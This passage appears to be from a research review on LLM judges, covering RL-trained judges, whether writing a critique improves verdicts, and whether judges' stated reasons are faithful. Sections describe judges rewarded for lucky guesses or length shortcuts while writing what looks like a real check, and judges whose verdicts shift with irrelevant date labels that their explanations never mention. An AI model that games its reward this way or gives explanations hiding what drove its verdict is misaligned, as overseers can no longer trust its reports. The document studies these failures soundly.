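With γ set to 10, the loss reaches zero only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. This probably makes the verdict's probability useless as a measure of confidence, which a developer who wants finer scores may need.

The 7-billion-parameter judge's average score over four benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 72.1. Most of the gain came from training it to imitate the filtered judgments, which raised the average to 69.9 on its own. Adding the margin loss raised it another 2.2 points, mainly because of one benchmark. Two other losses on the verdict token gave no real improvement.

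### How much accuracy the training adds

Three of these projects report a judge's RewardBench accuracy before and after training. The table gives these figures in per cent.

| Judge | Starting model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 → 85.7 | 32.3 → 42.0 |
| J1, 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 → 93.3 | 48.6 → 60.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 85.8 → 91.4 | – |
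| CompassJudger-2, 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 79.7 → 91.0 | 23.2 → 63.1 |
| CompassJudger-2, 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 85.6 → 92.6 | 59.8 → 65.5 |

The gains are large for small models and moderate for big ones, but some are less reliable than they look. The J1 developers chose which version of each model to keep by its RewardBench score, which may inflate the gains on that benchmark. On PPE Preference, which records human votes, the 70B judge improved only from 65.9% to 66.3%. CompassJudger-2's training data include graded answers from a source that Zhang and colleagues call MMLU but cite as MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench takes some of its questions from MMLU-Pro. If the questions overlap, that would help explain the rise from 23.2% to 63.1% on JudgeBench.

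It isn't clear that reinforcement learning beats simpler uses of the same labels. RM-R1 and the larger CompassJudger-2 started from the same model, and CompassJudger-2 did about as well without GRPO. *J1* reports the closest comparison, with EvalPlanner, a judge trained on the same pairs through two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scored 2.7 points higher on RewardBench and 11.8 higher on JudgeBench. At 70 billion, it scored 0.5 points lower on RewardBench and 3.4 higher on JudgeBench.

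Chen and colleagues also trained RM-R1's starting model to output answers without reasoning. Trained on the same data, this version scored 90.9% on RewardBench, close to RM-R1's 91.4%. RM-R1 led by more on RM-Bench (79.1% against 75.4%) and on RMB, another preference benchmark (73.0% against 65.9%). The answer-only version learned by imitation, so the difference reflects the training method as well as the reasoning.

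### Rewards earned by chance

All of these methods judge a critique by its verdict, so they reward lucky guesses. Such guesses also passed the filter in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. When there are two possible verdicts, an uninformative critique such as "both responses are thoughtful, but one is stronger" still leads to the right one about half the time. By contrast, a model that hasn't done the lamp sum is unlikely to guess 37.50.

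Suppose that 30% of a judge's critiques really check the responses and lead to the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other 70% check nothing and lead to the right verdict half the time. Then 27% of all judgments are correct after a real check and 35% are correct by luck, so more than half of the critiques that training reinforces contain no check. If a guess were right only 1% of the time, as it might be with a numerical answer, about 97% of the reinforced critiques would contain a real check.

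The judge still drifts towards checking, only more slowly, because over many items real checks earn an average reward of 0.9 and empty critiques earn 0.5. Shortcuts are a bigger danger than empty critiques because they do better than chance. If the longer response is the better one in 70% of the training pairs, and the judge's attempts to check hard answers succeed only 65% of the time, choosing the longer response earns more reward than checking. The judge can then base its verdicts on length while still writing what looks like a careful check.

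Results in *J1* suggest how often a judge can be rewarded for a correct verdict that depends on the order of the responses. The untrained 8B Llama model picked the right response in 54.7% of the PPE Correctness pairs, but in only 30.2% when it had to be right in both orders. About 45% of its correct verdicts were therefore not correct when the responses were swapped, and a reward based on one order would still have reinforced them. For the judge trained with the two-order reward, the share was about 25%.

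Requiring the judge to pick the correct response in both orders cuts the success rate of random guessing from 50% to 25%, and a judge that always picks the first response gets no reward. A judge can still favor longer responses, because swapping the order doesn't change their length. Asking for the best of four responses also lowers the odds of a lucky guess to 25%, but it doesn't remove such shortcuts either. Some researchers have therefore begun to reward the reasons themselves.

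There is some evidence that judges trained this way can give good verdicts but write poor critiques. RISE-Judge, a 7B judge trained with DPO, scores 88.2% on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues had three small models revise their answers using its critiques, and two of the models' revised answers scored about two points out of 100 lower than their originals. Critiques from CompassJudger-2 improved the answers of all three models.

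## Whether writing a critique first makes the verdict more accurate

RM-R1 beat an answer-only version of the same model, but the two judges were also trained differently, so the result doesn't show what written reasoning adds. A fair test changes only whether the judge writes a critique before its verdict. The base model and training data have to stay the same, because a judge trained on critiques may score better even when it doesn't write one. The method of reading the score also has to stay the same. In the TRACT experiments, a better loss combined with the expected score improved accuracy more than critiques did. Computation should be equal too, though this is the easiest factor to forget. A judge that writes 400 words before each verdict uses far more computation than one that prints a letter, and the second judge could use that computation to average many verdicts.

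Comparing judges with and without critiques also assumes that a judge asked for only a verdict doesn't reason first, which is hard to confirm. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep thinking after being told not to.

### An early test with ChatGPT

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to rate news summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each, such as coherence. They compared four prompts. With the first, ChatGPT was told to give only a score. With the second, it could reply in any form to an open question, such as how coherent the summary was on a given scale. With the third, it was told to give a score and then explain it, and with the fourth, to write an analysis and then give a score. For each item, they averaged 20 sampled ratings.

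The table shows how well the ratings matched human ratings, averaged over the four qualities. The first two columns give ordinary correlations, and the last gives Kendall's tau, which compares rankings.

| Prompt | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Summaries (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Open question | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
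| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

(The published tau values for chatbot replies are identical for the last two prompts on all four qualities. This looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

Chiang and Lee concluded that developers should always ask ChatGPT to explain or analyse when it rates. Their results support this advice, but most of the improvement didn't come from the reasons themselves. Asking for an explanation after the score, when it could no longer affect the score, raised the correlation nearly as much as asking for an analysis first. The open question also helped, although ChatGPT usually answered it with only a number.

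They suggest that a model that expects to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones. Or the words "score only" may have made ChatGPT rate badly. Either way, only the difference between the last two rows could come from reasoning before the score. That difference is small for the correlations and disappears for the ranking of summaries.

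### How a critique narrows the scores

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that writing a critique first often makes scores worse. They tested GPT-4o and three small judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, with and without an instruction to explain briefly before the verdict. The judges scored from 1 to 9, and the researchers used both the most likely score and the expected score.

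With the expected score, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. This included 15 of the 20 comparisons that used pointwise scoring and 15 of the 20 in which the judge scored both responses in one prompt. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench with pointwise scoring, and the arrows show the change when the explanation was removed.

| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score |
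|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 84.0 | 87.4 → 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 72.2 | 72.7 → 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 → 62.7 | 63.8 → 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 → 66.0 | 64.6 → 75.2 |

On average, removing the explanation raised accuracy by 1.4 points when the judge's most likely score was used and by 6.5 points when its expected score was used, so a developer who looked only at printed scores would have missed most of the effect.

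Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to sharpening. Before a judge writes anything, it may spread its probability over several scores. After it writes one line of reasoning, it tends to put nearly all the probability on the score that fits that reasoning. GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

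The lamp question shows how this can cost accuracy. Suppose that a judge does the sum correctly in 60% of its critiques. In those it gives the right answer, 37.50, an 8 and the wrong answer, 40, a 2. In the other 40% it gets the sum wrong and gives the opposite scores. If it writes one separate critique of each response, there are three possible results:

- The right answer wins with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
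- The wrong answer wins with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.
- The two answers tie in the remaining 48% of cases.

With half credit for ties, the judge's accuracy is 60%. If the judge writes no critique but is equally uncertain, it splits its probability 60 to 40 between the two scores. The expected scores are then 5.6 for the right answer and 4.4 for the wrong one, so the right answer always scores higher.

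In general, a score's variance has two parts. With c for the critique and s for the score:

Var(s) = average over c of Var(s | c) + variance over c of E(s | c)

A judge's uncertainty about a verdict includes both the uncertainty that remains after it writes a critique and the disagreement between the different critiques it could write. A single critique leaves out that disagreement. To include it, the judge would have to write several critiques and average the results.

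Wang and colleagues used one prompt design per format and one critique per judgment, rather than averaging several. So they showed that one brief explanation can be worse than none, but not that reasoning in general harms judges. Averaging may still not close the whole gap. In the designs that add a separate scoring layer to the judge, averaging 16 or 32 critiques gained less than a point.

### Choosing a winner instead of giving scores

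The same experiment gave the opposite result for small judges when they had to pick the better response without scoring either one. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent for this format. Wang and colleagues ran each judge on both orders of the two responses and averaged its probabilities.

| Judge | With an explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 68.6 |
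| Mistral 7B | 63.9 | 59.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.7 | 48.8 |

Their explanation is that comparing two responses is harder for a judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from a narrower spread. The spread also has less room to narrow when the only options are "first" and "second".

Prometheus 2's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% when it gave verdicts without writing explanations. Losing the chance to reason before the verdict would only lower accuracy towards the 50% expected from guessing, so the unfamiliar format probably caused the further drop.

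Small judges that compare two responses directly should therefore explain first, but they would do better to score each response separately. All three were most accurate on RewardBench when they gave separate scores without an explanation and the higher expected score determined the winner.

GPT-4o also ranked lists of responses more accurately when it wrote the ranking directly than when it compared every pair first. Its accuracy was 69.9% versus 62.4% on RM-Bench and 86.8% versus 83.7% on MT-Bench, the two benchmarks with independent labels.

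### Models trained to reason at length

The judges in these experiments wrote short explanations because they were prompted to. Some newer models have built-in reasoning, or thinking, that the user can switch on or off. This allows a cleaner test, because the same model can be compared with thinking on and off. Thinking isn't quite a critique, since it isn't written for a reader, but it comes before the verdict and can affect it in the same way.

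Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran this test on Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The judges compared pairs from RewardBench in both orders. The researchers also tried other ways to improve a judge with thinking switched off, including combining several verdicts and giving it a detailed rubric for each category. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent and the computation each method used relative to the plain judge.

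| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Thinking on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

Thinking raised the average over the four categories by about 10 points at every model size. This experiment is the closest of these to a fair test because it controls for computation. Using three times as much computation on repeated verdicts raised the largest model's average by less than a point.

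The exception is safety, where a rubric helped the two larger models much more than thinking did. Judging whether a refusal is correct requires knowing the policy, which a model can't work out on its own. The rubric lowered the smallest model's safety accuracy from 47.8% to 44.0%, while thinking brought it to 48.1%. All three scores are below chance.

Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant cues. On a sample of 1,000 items, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 83.4% without thinking to 91.3% with it. Thinking also raised consistency from 86.6% to 91.8% when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one response. Some of this improvement probably comes from greater accuracy, since a judge that has found the error in a response is less likely to follow a claim about what other people prefer.

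In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. They tested Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with and without thinking, using the same prompt and sampling temperature. Thinking improved accuracy most on mathematics and coding questions. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made accuracy worse. Larger models, which were already more accurate without thinking, also gained less from it.

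In the individual cases examined, thinking helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. It made little difference when the better response was obvious, and it did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network, the router, to decide from the question and the two responses whether the judge should think. On held-out data similar to the router's training data, the routed judge matched and often beat the judge that always thought, using about half the compute. Where it did better, the router must have skipped thinking in some cases where thinking would have made the verdict worse.

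The two teams disagree about how much extra computation thinking requires. Jayarao and colleagues report that it takes less than twice as much, though their own figures for reasoning questions run from about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much. Zhang and colleagues found that thinking used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. Much of the difference arises because Jayarao and colleagues also count the work of reading the prompt, which both modes have to do, so the extra writing raises the total by a smaller factor.

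### More reasoning in larger models

Tests on recent commercial models mostly compare different amounts of reasoning rather than reasoning with no reasoning. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 200 proofs at its default and highest reasoning settings. The higher setting increased reasoning tokens from about 2,400 to about 10,400 per proof and the total cost from $7.07 to $28.61. The model's verdicts agreed with the reference grades 84.0% of the time at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, with as many corrections as new mistakes.

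This null result concerns extra reasoning, because 2,400 tokens is already a lot of reasoning for a proof. In the same paper, agreement for the open model GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% with minimal reasoning to 84% with the most. The two results are compatible if grading a proof takes a certain amount of reasoning and more doesn't help.

### Separating the critique from repeated sampling

Morandi (2026) reports a large gain for a strong commercial model in *RTLC*. The method, "Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique", uses prompting and needs no training. The judge first gets instructions to explain the topic to a non-expert, look for gaps in its explanation and simplify it before giving a verdict. It does this ten times. The same model then reads all ten attempts, lists their strengths and weaknesses, and gives a final verdict.

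Morandi tested the method with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench. The table shows the accuracy after each step.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 64.6% |
| One verdict after explaining the topic | 74.0% |
| Majority of ten such verdicts | 77.7% |
| Critique of the ten attempts | 78.6% |

The critique step accounts for very little of the 14-point gain. In this step, the judge criticises its own attempts instead of the candidate responses, and this improved on a majority vote by 0.9 points, or about three pairs. Morandi argues that the step matters more than this suggests, because the critique was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the majority. But that would have put it 12 pairs ahead, or 3.4 points, so the two figures are inconsistent. Asking the judge to explain the topic and criticise itself in a single reply gave 70.4%, lower than asking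 it only to explain the topic.

The first two rows show that the score is 9.4 points higher when the judge writes before giving its verdict, though Morandi estimates from a preliminary test that about three of those points came from a stricter output format that made verdicts easier to extract. The remaining six or so are still a substantial gain on a benchmark where the right answer often requires calculation. It isn't clear that teaching is better than other ways of reasoning. In a pilot it beat plain step-by-step reasoning and two other prompts by 3 to 7 points, but the pilot had only 50 pairs, so its lead was at most four pairs.

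The full method also writes about 6,500 tokens per pair, while the plain judge writes five. Morandi reports that sampling repeatedly without the teaching instructions did worse than RTLC at every level of computation, so the extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain.

Repeated sampling can help much more when the judge gives scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2 with its built-in reasoning switched off. The judge scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place counted as a failure. Averaging eight scores per response instead of using one raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% and reduced ties from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. Adding one sentence to the prompt about what to look for, such as valid steps in mathematics, raised the accuracy of a single score to 74.7%.

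Repeated verdicts made almost no difference in Jayarao and colleagues' study, partly because their judges chose between two responses, so there were no tied scores for averaging to break. When scores can tie, a developer who compares a judge that samples once with one that writes several critiques and averages their scores could credit the critiques with a gain that came from averaging.

Lail and Markham didn't test the same models with reasoning switched on, and they didn't force them to answer with only a number. The models must have written more than a digit each time, because eight completions cost five times as much as one even though the prompt was charged only once.

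### Why the results disagree

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Jayarao and colleagues on the same benchmark, RewardBench, but their results agree where their tests match. Both had small judges pick the winner in the benchmark's reasoning pairs, and both found gains of 19 to 20 points when the judge explained or thought first. In Wang and colleagues' test, a brief explanation raised Llama 3.1 8B from 55.8% to 75.6% when only the judge's most likely choice counted. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen from 77.1% to 96.1%.

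Llama did better still on these pairs, at 87.6%, when it scored both responses in one prompt without an explanation and the verdict was based on their expected scores. Some of the gain from reasoning in a pairwise test may therefore just offset a format that suits small judges badly. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test expected scores with thinking switched off, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's gain would remain against that baseline. Probably a good deal would, because 96.1% is far above anything the small judges achieved without reasoning.

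Whether a critique helps depends on the kind of task, because it can only help if it adds something the judge didn't already have, as the lamp calculation does. Deciding whether a letter sounds friendly involves no calculation of that kind.

Writing a critique first helps a judge most on items it can get right only by working through them, so the judge's strength matters mainly in relation to the item's difficulty. GPT-4o's score on RewardBench changed by two points or less in every format, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained considerably on JudgeBench, which is much harder. The smallest Qwen model rose from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning pairs but remained below chance on hard chat pairs.

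It is less certain that trained reasoning is better than prompted reasoning, because none of these experiments compares the two in the same model under the same conditions. The best hint comes from position bias. Wang and colleagues found that brief explanations made severe position bias more common, while Qwen's thinking made its verdicts more consistent when the order of the answers changed. A likely reason is that a judge writing only two or three sentences tends to justify its initial verdict, whereas a model trained to solve long problems can notice and correct a mistake as it reasons.

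### When to have the judge write a critique

A critique is most likely to improve a verdict when the judge has to check something it is able to check, such as a proof, a program or a calculation. The case for a critique is stronger if the model has been trained to reason, or if it is a small model choosing between two responses. A developer should still compare the critique-writing judge with one that writes no critique and uses expected or averaged scores, which may be as accurate and cheaper to run.

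Critiques add little when the better response is obvious or when the judge has already reasoned enough to reach a verdict. They also can't supply missing information. If a judge lacks the safety policy, adding a rubric to the prompt helps more than adding an instruction to think.

Writing a critique first is most likely to make the verdict less accurate when a small judge model writes one brief critique and then gives a score on a scale. The risk is higher if the developer uses the expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. After a critique, the judge puts nearly all of its probability on one score, so the average no longer reflects the uncertainty that made it useful. Critiques can also reduce accuracy on simple questions, where the judge has nothing to check and may base its verdict on an irrelevant objection.

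## Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

A critique can make a judge more accurate without showing why the judge reached its verdict. A critique is faithful if its reasons produced the verdict, plausible if they sound right to a reader, and correct if they are true. One test of faithfulness is whether the score changes when the stated reason no longer applies. If a judge gave the lamp answer a 2 because the price is wrong, the same answer with the right price should get a higher score.

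The table shows five possible critiques of "Forty euros again, because the rise cancels the cut", each with a score of 2 out of 10.

| Critique | What lowered the score | Correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The right price is 37.50." | The wrong price | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The right price is 37.50." | A note that a student wrote the answer | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The right price is 35." | The judge's own mistake in the sum | No | Yes | Yes |
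| "The answer has only nine words." | Its length | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The answer leaves out sales tax." | The note about the student | No | Yes | No |

A critique that is true but did not affect the verdict is the hardest fault to notice. A reader who redoes the sum will find nothing wrong with the critique or the score. The problem appears only when the judge also gives a 2 to a student's correct answer. The remark about nine words looks much worse, but it would help a developer more because it shows what the judge is doing.

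Researchers have rarely studied whether a judge's written reasons are faithful, meaning that they reflect what produced the verdict. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) discusses a group of studies which found that written reasons bring judges' scores closer to human ones and make judges more transparent. None of those studies tested whether the reasons were faithful. Some didn't evaluate the reasons at all, and others checked only whether they were coherent or stable. Those checks can establish only face validity, the term in measurement theory for results that look plausible.

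### Why writing the critique first is not enough

Even when the critique comes first, the model has read the whole prompt before it starts writing, so it may already favour one response and write a critique to fit that verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, many judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation. Writing an explanation therefore does affect verdicts, but this result doesn't show that the effect came from the stated reasons.

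A model can also settle on a verdict early and still depend on the justification it writes afterward. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied a model that checks factual claims and can fill in its output in any order. It committed to a verdict within the first few steps, wrote a justification, and then relied on that justification as it refined the verdict. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance, the model still wrote a justification for the correct answer in 44% of cases. Most judges write from left to right and can't revise earlier text, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how they behave.

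Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their prompts hinted at a particular answer, and the models wrote their reasoning before answering. The models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought, according to the summary in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026).

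### Changing a label that should not matter

The same idea gives a causal test for judges. Researchers keep the candidate responses fixed and change a label unrelated to their quality. If the verdict changes, the label must have caused the change, and a critique that doesn't mention the label has left out a cause of the verdict.

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one response was labeled as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, so the dates decided at least 30 of the 100 verdicts. For Gemini the difference was 16 points. No explanation from either model mentioned a label. The explanations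 cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

Preferring a newer answer to a factual question can be legitimate, since an older one may be out of date, but the judge's explanation should then mention the date.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and found some exceptions. On the everyday questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points when the dates were swapped. On the stories, they mentioned the date in only 0% and 5% of explanations, although the shifts were nearly as large. Claude 3 Haiku's choices of story shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date.

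In both studies, the choice came before the reason. The studies are strong evidence that explanations written afterwards leave out real causes, but they don't test critiques written before the verdict.

### A fuller test on summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used a wider range of labels and tried two remedies. They wanted judges to meet two conditions:

P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

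E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

X stands for the document and its summaries, C for the labels, r for the verdict, e for the explanation and φ(e) for some measurable property of the explanation. The first condition is that the labels don't affect the verdict, and the second is that they don't affect the explanation on average. Tapwal and colleagues call this cue invariance and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons unrelated to its verdict.

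Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** summary 1 has a label saying that a language model wrote it, and summary 2 has one naming an older kind of program that extracts sentences from the document. (For the paraphrases, only the first label is true.)
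- **Flip:** the two labels are exchanged.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the exchanged labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

Under the plain prompt, the judge had to give a verdict and a short explanation. The first remedy, structured chain of thought, required it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the second, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge had to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes, and use the scores to reach a verdict.

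Tapwal and colleagues measured the effect on verdicts as the share of all changes from the blind condition that went in the label's direction. This share can mislead when few verdicts change, because if only one verdict changed, and it moved towards the label, the share would be 1, the maximum. The raw figures are clearer, and the table gives their range across the five judges.

| Prompt | Chose summary 1, Blind | Chose summary 1, Truth | Changed verdict after the reveal |
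|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 460–550 of 1,000 | 750–1,000 | 76–85% |
| Structured chain of thought | 97–206 | 660–920 | 76–82% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34–93 | 39–90 | 5–22% |

Labels strongly affected the judges under the first two prompts and hardly affected them under Proof-Before-Preference. The figures don't support Tapwal and colleagues' other conclusion, that structured reasoning makes judges more susceptible than the plain prompt does. Judges given the plain prompt never declared a tie and already chose summary 1 about half the time, so their figure could rise by only about 500. Those given the structured prompt declared many ties in the blind condition, so their figure could rise much further. With labels, four of the five models chose summary 1 less often under the structured prompt than under the plain one.

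As printed, both prompts also ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the structured prompt is a poor test of having the judge reason before it decides.

Much of Proof-Before-Preference's stability comes from ties, which made up 82% to 94% of its blind verdicts. Ties are reasonable for near-identical summaries, but a judge that called every pair a tie would get a perfect score on these tests. To show that the method is useful, researchers would also have to measure how often it picks the better summary when one is clearly better. The paper doesn't compare the three prompts on this.

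Two other results complicate the conclusion about labels. The flipped-label figures contradict each other because the paper defines which side the label favours in two different ways. In one set of counts, the plain judges still chose summary 1 at least 75% of the time after the labels were swapped. If those counts are right, some of the shift came from the summary's position or the mere presence of labels rather than their content. And when the two summaries were identical but had different labels, the judges declared a tie in 976 to 987 cases out of 1,000. Labels may influence a verdict mainly when a difference in wording can justify it, though the paper doesn't specify which prompt it used for this check.

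The evidence about the explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations written with and without labels for pairs whose verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the two embeddings on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances were 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpreted as substantial rewriting. But by their formula, 0.75 means that the embeddings point in largely opposite directions, which is hard to believe of two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

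The study also measured how often an explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. The highest rate was about 0.43, for Mistral 7B, and three models had rates of 0.10 or less. A rate of 0.5 would mean the explanations leaned toward neither label overall, so these results don't show that the explanations followed the labels.

In further tests, Tapwal and colleagues rewrote one summary in a different style but kept its facts the same. Verdicts and explanations changed least under Proof-Before-Preference and most under the structured prompt.

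The study covers only summarisation and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds. The differences between Proof-Before-Preference and the other prompts are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but nobody knows whether they would hold for larger judges or for tasks such as checking proofs.

### What studies of other tasks add

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether written reasoning affects answers by inserting text into models' private reasoning. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Without the inserted text, the expected item (here, Einstein) appeared more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a sentence telling the model to leave that item out, with either a mild justification or an outrageous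 one, such as hatred of humans. With this sentence, the expected items appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the justification.

The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. With the outrageous justification, the models gave the real reason in 1% to 18% of cases. With the mild one, the rates ranged from 14% for Qwen3 8B to 71% for Qwen3 235B. These figures may be somewhat low, because the paper describes asking the question after all 30,000 answers, including those that still named the item.

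This experiment is most relevant to judges that think privately and then write a critique for the user. The private reasoning probably does affect their verdicts, but the critique may not report it. The exact rates don't carry over to judges, though, because the models in the experiment were making lists and the researchers wrote the decisive sentence.

Du and colleagues measured the effect of each step in a model's reasoning without inserting anything. They stopped the reasoning at each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original final answer:

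importance of a step = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two almost identical steps about whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. When language models were asked to identify the important steps from the text, the best reached only about a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. The text of a critique is therefore unlikely to show which of its reasons affected the verdict.

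A smaller test in the same paper is closer to what judge models do. A 1.7-billion-parameter model decided whether people had behaved wrongly in 100 moral dilemmas. In 58% of its responses, at least one step of reasoning changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. After the researchers added a cue that suggested an answer, that share fell to 15%, and the model's agreement with the suggestion rose from 37% to 95%. With the cue, most of the reasoning apparently had little effect on the answer.

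Researchers could apply this method to judges. They could stop the lamp critique just before the calculation, have the judge finish it 50 times, then do the same from just after the calculation. If the score is nearly always low both times, having the calculation already written made little difference to the score. That wouldn't prove the critique unfaithful, because the judge might do the same calculation whenever it continues from the earlier point. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured importance.

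Emmons and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If this holds for judges, a critique of a difficult proof should explain the verdict more faithfully than a critique of a letter's tone.

### When unfaithful reasons are still useful

One objection is that faithfulness matters little, because a reader can check the reasons against the response. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar concession about models that explain people's choices. Such a model may be only a good predictor followed by a "persuasive narrator", but its account can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing.

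The objection works when the reason is specific, checkable by the reader, and enough to justify the verdict. If the lamp really costs 37.50, "Forty euros again" deserves a low score whatever caused the judge to give one. The same is true of a program that crashes or a quotation that isn't in the source.

Checking a judge's written reasons can fail to reveal bias when the reasons are true but don't determine which answer is better. For example, if one story has vivid imagery and the other has a tighter plot, a judge that prefers recent work could praise the imagery when the first story has the newer date and the plot when the second one does. Both reasons would pass a reader's check, and the bias would show up only when someone swapped the dates across many pairs. Marioriyad and colleagues warn that audits based on judges' explanations would miss much of this kind of bias.

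Relying on the critiques also fails when the reader wants to predict or correct the judge. A developer who reads "too little detail" in many critiques may rewrite the rubric's section on detail while the judge continues to base its verdicts on the dates. Giving the critiques to a second model doesn't solve this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that sees only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from reasons invented afterwards.

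Another approach is to describe the judge's behaviour over many cases instead of relying on what it writes about each one. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarises a judge's decisions about harmful content as a short set of rules and checks the rules against individual verdicts. The rules matched the judge's behaviour closely, but people struggled to understand them. Users found the rules significantly more useful than a simpler method, but the rules improved their understanding of the judge only marginally more.

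## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and training on the reasons

Two judges can reach the same correct verdict with reasons of very different quality. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements for a product called Tips. The advertisements must suggest playing a game in advance to relieve stress and stay within a "count limit" of 100. Response A never names the product, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters in most of its advertisements. Response B names the product and keeps to the limit, but doesn't mention playing in advance. Human experts preferred B and gave those four points as their reasons.

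OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, missing only the hashtags. o3-mini gave none of them. It praised B's emojis and clear labels and credited B with a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters, but didn't check whether A's advertisements were too long. A benchmark that scores only verdicts gives both models full marks.

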